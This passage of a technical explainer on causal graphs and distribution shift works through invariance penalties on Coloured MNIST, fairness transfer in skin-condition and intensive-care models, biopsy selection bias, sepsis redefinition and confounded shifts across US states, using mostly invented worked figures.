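| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

The bird figures are for the combination of bird and background on which the model did worst. CACM did far better than the other methods when only colour or lighting changed, but had no real advantage when only an independent attribute changed. IRM's 50.0% on coloured digits is no better than guessing, even though the researchers tuned every digit model on data resembling the test environment.

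The comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing the right penalty, because for digits and toys CACM received the colour or lighting of each training image, while the other methods received only the environment it came from. The simpler version of Waterbirds is a fairer test because every method received the background information. CACM led by six points there.

A more direct test compared different CACM penalties on the toys whose lighting changed. Requiring the representation to be independent of lighting gave 72.7% accuracy. Requiring this only among toys of the same type raised accuracy to 79.7%, and requiring it only among toys of the same type in the same environment raised it to 85.4%. The environments contained different toys, so E also affected shape, which created an extra path that conditioning on E blocked. On the digits, whose shapes had the same distribution in every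 environment, conditioning on E made almost no difference.

Even the worst of these penalties did better than ordinary training, which scored 65.5%, so a wrong penalty can be better than none. But when the researchers increased the penalty's weight, accuracy fell below 40%.

Knowing the kind of tie helps us remove colour from a model's predictions, but not decide whether to remove it. The penalty for a causal tie is the same whether p will be 11% or 90%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) at least makes the sizes of the changes explicit, in a newer benchmark that arranges coloured and rotated digits in a grid of environments, each with its own angle and value of p.

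### Matching the method to the graph

CACM requires the nuisance attribute to be recorded, or at least known. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, address the case where only the environment is recorded. They assume that an unknown nuisance factor affects the inputs but not the label, and that its association with the label comes from a hidden common cause whose distribution varies between environments. They prove that only three families of graph satisfy these assumptions, and that each requires a different kind of invariance.

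| Family | Example | What the representation should satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Diagnosing eye disease from photographs taken in clinics with different lighting | Independent of E given the label |
| Confounded outcome | Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, when cheerful people write and read some kinds of review more often | Independent of E |
| Confounded descendant | Predicting disease from tests that measure both its causes and its effects | Label independent of E given the representation |

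IRM is a weaker form of the third condition, so it suits the third family. Wang and Veitch classify Coloured MNIST as anticausal, with the label causing both shape and colour. The original dataset fits a graph with the arrow between shape and label pointing either way, because high and low labels are about equally common in every environment.

The causal direction between shape and label matters once the labels become unbalanced. If the label causes the shape, a change in the share of high labels is a label shift, which also changes P(label | shape). Shape then fails IRM's condition, as colour does.

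Wang and Veitch tested this on the two-bit problem, using four training environments in which between 10% and 90% of labels were high and p was between 5% and 20%. IRM learned to predict "high" only when shape and colour both indicated "high". With p at 90% and balanced labels, that rule is 42.5% accurate, which is worse than guessing. When they reweighted the training data so that high and low labels were equally common in every environment, IRM ignored colour and reached the ideal 75%.

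When Wang and Veitch reversed the arrow, so that shape caused the label and the distribution of shapes varied, the results reversed too. Ordinary IRM reached 75% accuracy, while the reweighted version gave the same output for every image because reweighting had destroyed the stable relation between shape and label. They point out that researchers often reweight unbalanced labels as a matter of routine without reporting it, although reweighting is appropriate for only one of the two graphs.

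Choosing between these conditions is unnecessary if the nuisance factor is known and easy to alter. Wang and Veitch prove that a model learns the right invariance under all three families if it has to treat every altered version of an input identically. For Coloured MNIST, this means showing the model each digit in both red and green. However, the alterations must not affect anything that truly bears on the label. Changing a bird's colour in a photograph, for example, might change which species the photograph shows.

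## Skin-condition and intensive-care models: several mechanisms change at once

Researchers know which one mechanism the environment changes in Coloured MNIST because they built the dataset. A hospital that adopts a model usually doesn't know which mechanisms differ from those in the training data, or how many. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested separately for each arrow from the environment node. They studied two models whose accuracy gaps between patient groups changed when the setting changed.

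The first model identifies skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. The researchers trained ten copies on 12,024 adult cases from an American teledermatology service and tested them on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the right condition was among the model's top three:

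| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between adult age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The Colombian data also included 544 children, an age group missing from the training data, but the model did better on them (85.3%) than on any group of adults.

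The second model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's intensive-care records to predict whether the patient will stay more than three days. All the data came from one American hospital. The general units, which supplied the training data, had 17,641 patients, and the two cardiac units had 10,442. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units (79.7%) than in the general units (78.6%), but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, although accuracy rose by more than 4 points for patients aged 45 to 64 and by less than 1 point for those over 65.

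### Testing for one arrow at a time

The tests require a causal graph, which the researchers drew themselves using the conventions of joint causal inference. In the dermatology graph, age and sex (A) affect the skin condition (Y), and both A and Y affect the photographs (X). The tests check which of these three variables also have an arrow from E.

To test for an arrow from E to a variable U, the researchers:

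1. Split each environment's data into two parts, one for calculating weights and one for the comparison.
2. Train a classifier to guess from U's parents which environment a record came from.
3. Weight each record by one divided by the probability that the classifier gives to the record's true environment. If the classifier is accurate, U's parents then have the same distribution in both environments.
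4. Replace U with a summary if it has many dimensions. For photographs, the summary is the output of a model that predicts the skin condition.
5. Test whether the weighted mean of U is the same in both environments, repeating the procedure on resampled data to reduce noise.

If U has no parents, steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

Suppose that in both countries a rash accounts for 2% of cases among younger patients and 10% among older ones. If three-quarters of the American patients are young and three-quarters of the Colombian patients are old, the rash makes up 4% of American cases and 8% of Colombian ones. Weighting both countries to have equal numbers of young and old patients gives 6% in each. The test therefore correctly indicates no arrow from E to the skin condition.

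But if the rates in Colombia are reversed, so that the rash accounts for 10% of cases among younger patients and 2% among older ones, the weighted average is still 6% and the test misses the change. The test can therefore provide evidence of an arrow when the weighted means differ, but not evidence against one when they are equal.

The researchers first checked the method by comparing random samples of the American skin data with each other, which should produce false alarms 5% of the time. The actual rate was 2% to 8.5% for the skin conditions and 2% to 7% for the photographs. They then removed younger patients with acne from one sample, which raised the average age of acne cases by about 10 years. The test correctly detected changes in age and in the frequency of acne, and correctly found no change in the photographs.

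Finally, they shuffled the labels at random. The test detected changes in 19 of the 27 labels but none in the photographs. The researchers count this as a success because they had not altered the photographs. But the labels no longer matched the photographs, so P(X | Y, A) had changed. According to the graph, the test should have found an arrow from E to X, so it seems to have missed a large change.

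### Dermatology: arrows into every variable

The researchers found a compound shift between the United States and Colombia, with all three arrows present. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian data, while the proportions of men and women were similar. After weighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 conditions still differed in frequency. After weighting for the condition as well, one dimension of the image summary differed.

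We can use d-separation to find when a model's fairness gaps are guaranteed to stay the same in a new environment. Demographic parity requires the model's average prediction to be the same for every group. Equalised odds requires this only among patients with the same true outcome. The gap in demographic parity stays the same if A separates E from the model's inputs, and the gap in equalised odds stays the same if A and Y together do so. The error rate among patients with identical inputs is also guaranteed to stay the same if those inputs separate E from Y.

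For a model that uses X and A, the dermatology graph gives these results:

| Arrows from E | Error rate for identical inputs | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into age and sex only | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Into the condition only | May change | May change | Stable |
| Into the photographs only | May change | May change | May change |
| Into all three | May change | May change | May change |

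The accuracy gap, which grew so much in Colombia, is guaranteed to stay the same only if A separates E from both X and Y, which happens only when the shift is purely demographic.

The graph with all three arrows correctly represents the shift, but it implies no independence between E and any other variable. It would look the same if the gap between age groups had shrunk, and it doesn't show which arrow caused the change. A different mix of conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also changed within a single condition. For seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, although the samples were small.

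### Intensive care: arrows that may be missing

The intensive-care graph also includes previous illnesses and treatments. The researchers found arrows from E to both of these and to age and sex. For example, 65% of the cardiac patients were men, compared with 50% of the others. Using a threshold of p < 0.05, they found no evidence of an arrow from E to laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or to length of stay (p = 0.18).

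If those two arrows really are absent, the graph does imply a stable relation. The recorded variables together separate E from length of stay, so two patients with identical records have the same chance of a long stay in either kind of unit. But this does not make the gap between groups stable. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients without heart disease and 70% of patients with it, wherever they are treated:

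| | Younger patients with heart disease | Older patients with heart disease | Accuracy, younger | Accuracy, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General units | 10% | 20% | 88% | 86% |
| Cardiac units | 20% | 60% | 86% | 78% |

The gap grows from 2 points to 8 because the groups contain different patients. One proposed remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the fairness conditions, but Schrouff and colleagues report that in this graph no inputs would be left.

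The absence of the two arrows is also doubtful. To test for an arrow to length of stay, the researchers had to balance age, sex, previous illnesses and counts of 5,873 treatments. Using these variables, a classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart 87% of the time, which means that many patients in one had few counterparts in the other. The researchers warn that the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

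### One omitted cause, several arrows

The intensive-care graph omits the reason for admission, which was also missing from the model's data. Schrouff and colleagues describe it as a main driver of all the variables. It presumably also determines which unit a patient goes to, in which case the environment is not exogenous. For example, someone admitted after a heart attack goes to a cardiac unit and receives heart drugs. The tests would find an arrow from the unit to the treatments even if the unit did not affect the choice of drugs.

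Skin type may play a similar role in dermatology. It affects how photographs look and which conditions people get, and the mix of skin types differed between the American and Colombian patients, but the graph includes only age and sex. Even if the two groups differed only in age and skin type, the tests could find arrows from the environment variable into the condition and the photographs. Repeating the tests with skin type as a parent of both would show whether those arrows remain.

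The results also depend on the direction of the arrows in the assumed graph. Schrouff and colleagues treat the task as anticausal, with the condition causing the photographs. But clinicians supplied the American labels, and if they did so by looking at the photographs, the task is causal by Castro and colleagues' test. The right comparison would then be P(Y | X, A), and the observed change in P(Y | A) could come entirely from the photographs. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the labels were close to the true conditions.

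The number of arrows the tests find is a poor measure of the size of a shift because it also depends on sample size. The researchers repeated the analysis on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, and 25 conditions and 21 dimensions of the image summary differed from the American data. The shift was probably larger than in Colombia, since the accuracy gap between age groups was 21 points, but there were also almost 12 times as many cases. Biopsies had confirmed some of the Australasian diagnoses, and the test cannot distinguish a difference in how people made the diagnoses from a difference in how common the conditions were.

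Larger samples would not remove the need for assumptions. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove this in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* for tests of whether P(U | parents) is the same in two environments. If the parents are continuous variables, such as blood pressure, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every data distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference, however large the sample. Intuitively, no two patients have exactly the same blood pressure, so a test has to assume something about how similar patients compare. It could assume that the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with blood pressure, or that weights like those in step 3 can be estimated accurately.

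The comparison is even harder when a variable has many parents. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, give an example of a standard test becoming useless with 200 conditioning variables. Their test uses generative models to simulate outcomes for given values of those variables. But it is designed for paired data, such as a patient's real outcome and a model's simulated one, so it doesn't directly apply to comparisons between different patients in different units.

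### What partial knowledge is good for

Even an incomplete picture of the shift can help rule out remedies. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to equalise the odds across age groups in the general units. The largest gap in accuracy fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units. In the cardiac units, it rose to 11.4 points, and the gap in equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. This failure was foreseeable from the graph, which shows that the shift is not purely demographic. A fairness correction made in one environment is generally guaranteed to carry over only when the shift is demographic.

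Training on more varied data did not help much either. The researchers added the Australasian cases to the American ones and tested the new skin model in Colombia. The accuracy of its first choice differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups, compared with 11.5 for the original model. The extra data also introduced a new mismatch, because cancers were now more common in the training data than in Colombia.

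Another common remedy is to balance the training data, for example so that each condition is equally common at every age. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that this is not equivalent to deleting an arrow from the graph. The balanced data may lack the independences implied by the graph with that arrow removed, so a second correction based on the modified graph can fail.

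In the dermatology data, the test found no change in the frequency of 24 of the 27 conditions after accounting for age and sex. This suggests looking first at the other three, though it doesn't prove that the frequencies of the 24 were stable. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can run such tests before choosing a remedy. They also suggest predicting something less consequential than a diagnosis, such as the outline of a lesion, and running a model in a new hospital without acting on its predictions at first.

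A later approach improves performance without identifying the arrows. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on labelled and unlabelled medical images, then used it to create extra training images that represented each demographic group equally and kept each disease as common as before. In new settings, this improved a dermatology model's sensitivity to high-risk conditions by 63.5% and made its fairness gap 7.5 times smaller. For chest X-rays, performance improved by 5.2% and the gap shrank by 44.6%. The method doesn't guarantee similar gains at the next hospital, but these results show that a model can improve under a complicated shift even when nothing in the graph is stable enough to rely on.

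### Identifying the type of shift without labels

To test for arrows into the condition or the photographs, a hospital needs labelled cases, which may take weeks to obtain if the diagnosis depends on a biopsy. The method that Roschewitz and colleagues developed for medical images, described earlier, needs no new labels, but it can only distinguish between a change in prevalence, a change in the images, and a change in both.

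It combines two detectors. One compares the distribution of the diagnostic model's outputs, and the other compares summaries of the images from a separate network trained without labels. The output detector is better at finding changes in prevalence, but it found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammogram exams, the output detector found only 25% of scanner changes, while detectors using image summaries from trained networks found at least 80%.

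If either detector finds a shift, the method adjusts the old data for prevalence, as described earlier. It reports a mixed shift if this adjustment removes a difference in the outputs but the images still differ. With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified combined changes in sex and prevalence 97% of the time in one chest X-ray dataset and 75% in another. For combined changes in image source and prevalence, it was correct 100% of the time for retinal photographs, but only 77% for X-rays and 79% for mammograms.

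Comparing outputs can mislead when a new scanner affects them. In the earlier example, analysts mistook a better scanner for a fall in prevalence to 1.7%. Adjusting the old data to that prevalence would make the share of positive results match, so the method could report a mixed shift when only the scanner had changed. In a published peer review of Roschewitz and colleagues' paper, the reviewer was also concerned that the study did not test whether knowing the type of shift leads to better corrections.

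Some shifts need no correction because they do not affect the model's predictions. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs. A monitor that compared representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none. The researchers also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. The representation monitor then raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Neither kind of alarm measures harm, so the researchers tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the classifiers' Brier scores. The best predictor was the change in the average predicted probabilities, which a hospital can calculate without labels.

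## Biopsy referrals and sepsis definitions: selection and changes of meaning

In all the graphs so far, arrows leave the environment node E but none enter it. Arrows out of E poorly represent cases where a patient's condition determines whether a dataset includes the patient, or where a label changes meaning between datasets.

### Lesions that nobody biopsied

Castro and colleagues describe a melanoma dataset that contains only lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. A model trained on it might later have to assess any mole that worries a patient.

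In this invented example, a clinic sees 10,000 lesions. Of these, 2% are melanomas and 10% are irritated, perhaps from rubbing against clothing. Irritation is unrelated to melanoma but makes harmless moles look suspicious.

| | All lesions | Share biopsied | Biopsied lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, irritated | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Melanoma, not irritated | 180 | 90% | 162 |
| Harmless, irritated | 980 | 50% | 490 |
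| Harmless, not irritated | 8,820 | 5% | 441 |

In the full population, 2% of lesions are melanomas whether or not they are irritated. Among biopsied lesions, the figure is 3.5% for irritated lesions and 26.9% for the rest. A model trained on the biopsies would learn to treat irritation as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

The graph is melanoma → biopsy ← irritation. Biopsy is a collider, and the dataset contains only lesions for which its value is "yes".

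If we represent this with an environment node E, treating the biopsied lesions and the full population as two environments, the graph melanoma ← E → irritation allows both frequencies to differ between the datasets. But the graph also implies that melanoma and irritation are independent within each dataset, because fixing E blocks the only path between them. This is false for the biopsied lesions. Adding an arrow between melanoma and irritation would allow the dependence, but it would also mean that one causes the other.

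The standard solution is a selection node, S, which is 1 for units in the dataset and 0 for the others. The training data then come from P(X, Y | S = 1), and the model is used on P(X, Y). The name is confusing because selection diagrams also use the letter S for their environment nodes. Hünermund and Bareinboim use both kinds of node and distinguish them by the direction of their arrows. A node for differences between populations has only outgoing arrows, while a node for inclusion in the sample has only incoming ones. Pearl and Bareinboim leave sample-inclusion nodes out of their theory of selection diagrams, which they restrict to "nature-induced, not man-made disparities".

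### When selected data are still usable

The rule for selection resembles the one for environments. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that P(Y | Z) can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if Z d-separates Y from S. Castro and colleagues apply this idea to images:

| What inclusion depends on | Graph | What stays the same | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | X → S | P(Y \| X) | Population or acquisition shift |
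| Label | Y → S | P(X \| Y) | Prevalence shift |
| Both | X → S ← Y | Neither, in general | None of the five shifts |

If doctors choose lesions for biopsy only by how they look in the photograph, X blocks the path from melanoma to S. A model that uses the whole photograph can then learn the right P(Y | X), and the misleading pattern in the example arises only because the input is reduced to whether the lesion is irritated. But a doctor may also ask whether the mole has changed recently, and if nobody records the answer, the path melanoma → change → S remains open. And if doctors never biopsy a certain kind of mole, the dataset has no labels for it, just as the Los Angeles trial had no results for people over 80.

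Data on the full population can help correct for selection. Castro and colleagues distinguish selection, where whole records are absent, from missingness, where records lack only some measurements. A clinic that photographs every mole lacks only the labels of the unbiopsied ones. Suppose doctors choose which moles to biopsy by appearance alone, 10% of all moles look suspicious, and biopsies find melanoma in 16% of suspicious moles and 0.5% of the others. The melanoma rate among all moles is then 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 2%.

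This fails if something unrecorded affects both selection and the outcome. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a classic study of women's wages, which are observable only for women who choose to work. Unrecorded factors affect both a woman's potential wage and her decision to work, so no set of recorded variables separates the two. Recovering the relation for all women then requires assumptions about the form of the equations.

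Selection can also differ between environments, so the graph needs both an environment node E and a selection node S, with an arrow E → S. Suppose another clinic sees the same mix of lesions but biopsies 25% of harmless moles that are not irritated, instead of 5%. Melanomas would make up 6.3% of its biopsies, compared with 16.2% at the original clinic. P(X | Y) would change as well as P(Y), because the share of harmless biopsied moles that are irritated would fall from 53% to 18%. Correcting for prevalence, as one would for label shift, would therefore not be enough. Butler and colleagues warn that differences in referral or biopsy practices can link the hospital to the diagnosis. If hospitals also differ in how they mark suspicious areas of skin before photographing them, a model may learn to use the marks as a shortcut.

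### Replacing selection with an ordinary causal model

Often nobody knows exactly how units entered a dataset. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows how to convert a model with selection into an ordinary structural causal model of the selected units.

They illustrate it with a car mechanic. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and the mechanic sees only cars that have failed to start. Suppose that 20% of all cars have a flat battery and 5% have a broken starter, independently of each other. The conversion has three steps:

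1. Merge the background variables that selection has made dependent. Here, these are the causes of a flat battery and of a broken starter.
2. Replace their distribution with the one among selected units. Of the cars that fail to start, 79.2% have only a flat battery, 16.7% have only a broken starter and 4.2% have both.
3. Remove the selection variable from the model.

The new graph has a double-headed arrow between battery and starter. Such an arrow traditionally stands for a hidden common cause, and Chen and colleagues extend it to cover selection too. Some notation of this kind is generally necessary. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2026) notes that an ordinary acyclic graph of the observed variables is usually inadequate once hidden variables and selection are left out.

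The converted model correctly predicts that charging the battery will start 79.2% of the cars in the workshop and that replacing the starter will start 16.7%. A model of all cars would predict 95% and 80%. The mechanic needs only the converted model and doesn't have to know that the cars were selected.

The conversion preserves the distribution of the remaining variables among the selected units. It also preserves the effects of interventions on any variable that does not affect selection. Standard methods, such as adjusting for common causes, therefore work on the new graph without modification.

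The converted model can fail to preserve the effects of interventions on causes of selection. Suppose a cream cures irritation, and we want to know what share of biopsied lesions would be melanomas if everyone used it. If patients use it before seeing the doctor, fewer harmless moles look suspicious, and the share rises from 16.2% to 26.9%. The converted model instead keeps the same 1,111 biopsied lesions and removes their irritation, so the share stays at 16.2%. This answers a counterfactual question about those lesions, which is also legitimate but different. Chen and colleagues prove that no ordinary model can always preserve the effects of such interventions, so they mark the causes of selection as variables on which nobody should intervene. The mechanic avoids the problem because she charges the battery after the car has failed to start, when selection has already happened.

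The double-headed arrow also doesn't show whether a dependence comes from selection, a common cause or both, and the data may not be enough to tell. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) gives an example in which a model with a hidden variable and a model with selection imply the same rank constraints, a type of pattern in the correlations, among four observed variables. Selected data can also contain independences that don't follow from the converted graph, which violates the faithfulness assumption. For example, if turning a switch off disconnects two variables and the dataset includes only units with the switch off, the variables are independent in the data, although the graph may still have an arrow between them.

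For distribution shift, the converted model's main limitation is that it describes only the selected units. It would help a doctor reason about biopsied lesions, but using a model on every mole still requires knowing how doctors chose which ones to biopsy, or having data on the moles they didn't biopsy.

### Country and age in COVID-19 data

Selection can even affect the environment node. Chen and colleagues reconsider von Kügelgen and colleagues' 2021 analysis of COVID-19 deaths during the first outbreaks in China and Italy. The data covered infected people and included their country, age and whether they died. Country and age were dependent, which a graph with an environment node would normally represent as country → age.

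Chen and colleagues consider this arrow unreasonable as a causal claim, because it implies that randomly assigning people to countries would immediately change their ages. They propose a double-headed arrow instead. The data include only people who were alive in early 2020 and had a registered infection, and both country and age may affect whether someone meets these conditions.

The choice between country → age and a double-headed arrow matters for measuring the effect of a country's treatment strategy, but not for predicting deaths from age and country together. With country → age, the difference in age is part of the country's total effect on deaths, whereas with the double-headed arrow, age is a source of bias that the analysis has to adjust for. Dawid's convention avoids the disagreement by treating the environment as a label, but the resulting graph can't be used to decide whether to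 adjust for age.

### When the definition of sepsis changed

Selection changes which patients are in the data, whereas a new definition can change the labels even when the patients are identical. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis replaced Sepsis-2. Butler and colleagues describe this as a move from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as having sepsis.

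The following invented figures for 1,000 patients with an infection use simplified versions of the two definitions:

| | Patients | Sepsis-2 | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and organ dysfunction | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Inflammation only | 300 | Yes | No |
| Organ dysfunction only | 50 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 450 | No | No |

The number of sepsis cases falls from 500 to 250, although nobody's health has changed. A model that reproduced the old label perfectly would flag 500 patients, of whom only 200 meet the new definition, and would miss the other 50 who meet it.

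We can represent this with the graph inflammation → label ← organ dysfunction and an arrow from E to the label. This is formally correct, and Castro and colleagues call such a change an annotation shift. But the graph would be the same if the hospital had merely become careless about recording diagnoses. And because E points directly at the label, no choice of inputs is guaranteed to give a stable prediction.

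A more detailed graph treats Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 as two variables. Inflammation causes Sepsis-2, organ dysfunction causes Sepsis-3, and neither has an arrow from E. Every patient has a value for both, whatever the year, and E affects only which one the hospital records. If the old records include measurements of organ function, researchers can therefore work out the Sepsis-3 label for past patients and retrain the model. If the records contain only the Sepsis-2 label, the Sepsis-3 label is missing data, and the model can't simply be corrected.

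The arrow E → Y represents the change in the recorded label but does not show that the prediction target itself has changed. A selection diagram compares the mechanisms for a variable V in two populations, so whoever draws the diagram must already have decided that V is the same variable in both. If one patient could have different values under the two sepsis definitions, it is clearer to draw two variables.

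### A disease without a code

New categories cause a similar problem. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no code in ICD-10, an international list of diagnoses, until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with ordinary pneumonia and 60 with COVID-19 each month, and codes them all as pneumonia until a COVID-19 code is introduced. Recorded pneumonia then falls from 160 cases to 100, while COVID-19 appears to rise from 0 to 60. The graph disease → code ← E can represent this change if the true disease is a hidden node. But the old codes don't show which 60 patients had COVID-19, and a model trained on them has no COVID-19 category to predict. COVID-19 was also a new disease, so a comparison with 2019 needs another arrow, from E to disease.

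### Better tests and the Will Rogers phenomenon

Better diagnosis can also change what a category contains. In the Will Rogers phenomenon, more sensitive tests move patients between stages of a disease without any change in their health or treatment. (The name comes from a joke, attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the one they moved to.)

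Suppose doctors class 100 cancer patients as early-stage and 100 as late-stage. A new scanner then finds that the cancer has spread in 20 of the early-stage patients. Half of these 20 will survive, compared with 90% of the other early-stage patients and 30% of the late-stage ones.

| | Patients before | Survival before | Patients after | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 100 | 82% | 80 | 90% |
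| Late stage | 100 | 30% | 120 | 33% |

Survival improves within each stage, even though the same 112 of the 200 patients survive. The graph is E → recorded stage ← true extent → survival. Recorded stage is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path from E to survival, and P(survival | recorded stage) can change. An environment node represents this shift well as long as the graph includes the true extent of the disease. But if the recorded stage is the model's only input, the only stable prediction under this graph is the average survival rate.

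### Links that exist in only one environment

Sepsis also shows a more general problem with requiring environments to share one graph. In the simplified example, inflammation affects the label only under Sepsis-2, and organ dysfunction affects it only under Sepsis-3.

The theory can handle some differences in structure. If a variable exists in both environments but one hospital doesn't record it, the shared graph can still include it, and Hünermund and Bareinboim cite a complete algorithm for deciding whether a prediction can be transferred. It is less clear what to do with a variable that has no counterpart, such as the result of a COVID-19 test in 2018. An analyst could set it to "not done" for every 2018 patient, but the 2018 data would then contain no information about how the result relates to other variables.

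Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their diagrams need "a more elaborated graphical representation" when an arrow reverses between populations or when the source population has arrows that the target lacks. An arrow can reverse even within one body. In an example from *Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (2019), the hormone TSH triggers the release of the thyroid hormone T4, which later suppresses the release of TSH. A shared graph is still a standard requirement. Lelova and colleagues include it in their definition of a selection diagram, as does *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026).

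The usual reply is to draw the union of the graphs, which contains every arrow that exists in at least one environment. Algorithms that pool the data, such as those of Mooij and colleagues, aim to find such a graph. For sepsis, the union has arrows into the label from inflammation, organ dysfunction and E. All of its independences hold under both definitions, but it leaves out some that hold under only one. For example, it doesn't show that under Sepsis-3 the label is independent of inflammation given organ dysfunction, so a hospital that already measures organ function would not need to measure inflammation to predict the label. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) warns that a single graph inferred from mixed samples cannot show how the underlying graphs differ, which may matter when choosing treatments for individual patients.

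### Labelling arrows by context

Another option is to label each arrow with the contexts in which it exists. This restores the missing information, but the labels are hard to infer from data.

Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, give an example from climate science. Soil moisture and the flow of heat through evaporation form a feedback loop when the soil is dry but not when it is wet. Splitting the data into wet and dry periods and inferring a graph for each introduces the same selection bias as in the biopsy data. Rain and evaporation both affect whether soil is dry, so looking only at dry periods conditions on a collider and creates a false link between them. Pooling the periods avoids this bias but cannot show which arrows exist only in dry soil. Günther and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that chooses, for each independence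 test, whether to use the pooled data or a single context.

A link can also disappear from the data without any change in the mechanism. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, imagine a variable that depends on temperature only above freezing. If winter temperatures never rise above 0°C, the variable is independent of temperature in the winter data, so the paper's descriptive graph for winter leaves out the arrow from temperature. The paper's physical graph keeps the arrow because the mechanism is the same all year.

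On an unusually warm winter day, a model based on the physical graph can use what it learned in summer, while one based on the descriptive graph will ignore the temperature. In the sepsis example, the arrow from inflammation really is absent under the new definition, so using the old relation would be a mistake. A label such as "absent in winter" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Data can sometimes show whether the mechanism changed. If the contexts share a range of temperatures and the variable responds differently within that range, the mechanism must have changed. If the ranges don't overlap, this comparison is impossible, but the rest of the graph may help. A changed mechanism requires an arrow from the context to the affected variable, so if the context is not directly linked to either end of the vanishing arrow, a changed mechanism cannot explain why the arrow vanished.

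### Organisational changes

All these representations assume that someone can say which variables a change affects. Butler and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own framework. They argue that an AI system's performance in a hospital also depends on workflows, policy targets, resource allocation, and professional norms and values, and that such factors "might resist formal mathematical representation". Sometimes it may be unclear how to detect a shift or even what to look for. They cite models trained on Western medical data that fail to adapt to local dialects and cultural descriptions of symptoms in poorer countries.

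They suggest studying a hospital's institutions and working practices alongside the causal graph. However, they do not show that any particular organisational change is impossible to draw, and their own lung cancer example represents a new screening policy with a single arrow. A change with many small effects is harder to draw. If a hospital begins to reward doctors for diagnosing sepsis quickly, they may order more tests, record borderline cases differently and pay less attention to other conditions. Drawing an arrow from E to every variable the change might affect would make the graph useless, but an analyst who leaves out any of those arrows needs to know how the doctors responded. The analyst is more likely to learn this by observing and interviewing the doctors than from the dataset.

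## Predictions across US states: a hidden cause changes

Some changes are easy to draw in a causal graph but leave a model with no stable relation to use. This happens when the environment affects a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the inputs and the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns from households in one US state to predict who receives food stamps, a benefit for buying groceries, and is then used in another state. A state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and its chance of receiving food stamps, but the data don't record them. The graph has an arrow from the environment E to the hidden confounder U, and arrows from U to the inputs X and the outcome Y. It also has an arrow from X to Y, because income affects who qualifies for food stamps.

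### One arrow changes every distribution

In this invented example, U is 1 for households in areas where jobs are scarce and 0 for other households. X is 1 for households with a low income, and Y is 1 for households that receive food stamps. Two relations are the same in every state:

- The share of households with a low income is 20% where U = 0 and 80% where U = 1.
- A household's chance of receiving food stamps is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6U.

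The states differ only in the share of households that live where jobs are scarce, which is 20% in the first state and 80% in the second.

In the first state, 16% of households have a low income and live where jobs are scarce (0.2 × 0.8), and another 16% have a low income and live elsewhere (0.8 × 0.2). Half of low-income households therefore have U = 1, and a low-income household's chance of receiving food stamps is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%. In the second state, 94% of low-income households have U = 1, so the chance is 86%.

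| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a low income | 32% | 68% |
| Households that receive food stamps | 28% | 72% |
| Low-income households that receive them | 60% | 86% |
| Other households that receive them | 14% | 40% |
| Recipients with a low income | 68% | 82% |
| Non-recipients with a low income | 18% | 32% |

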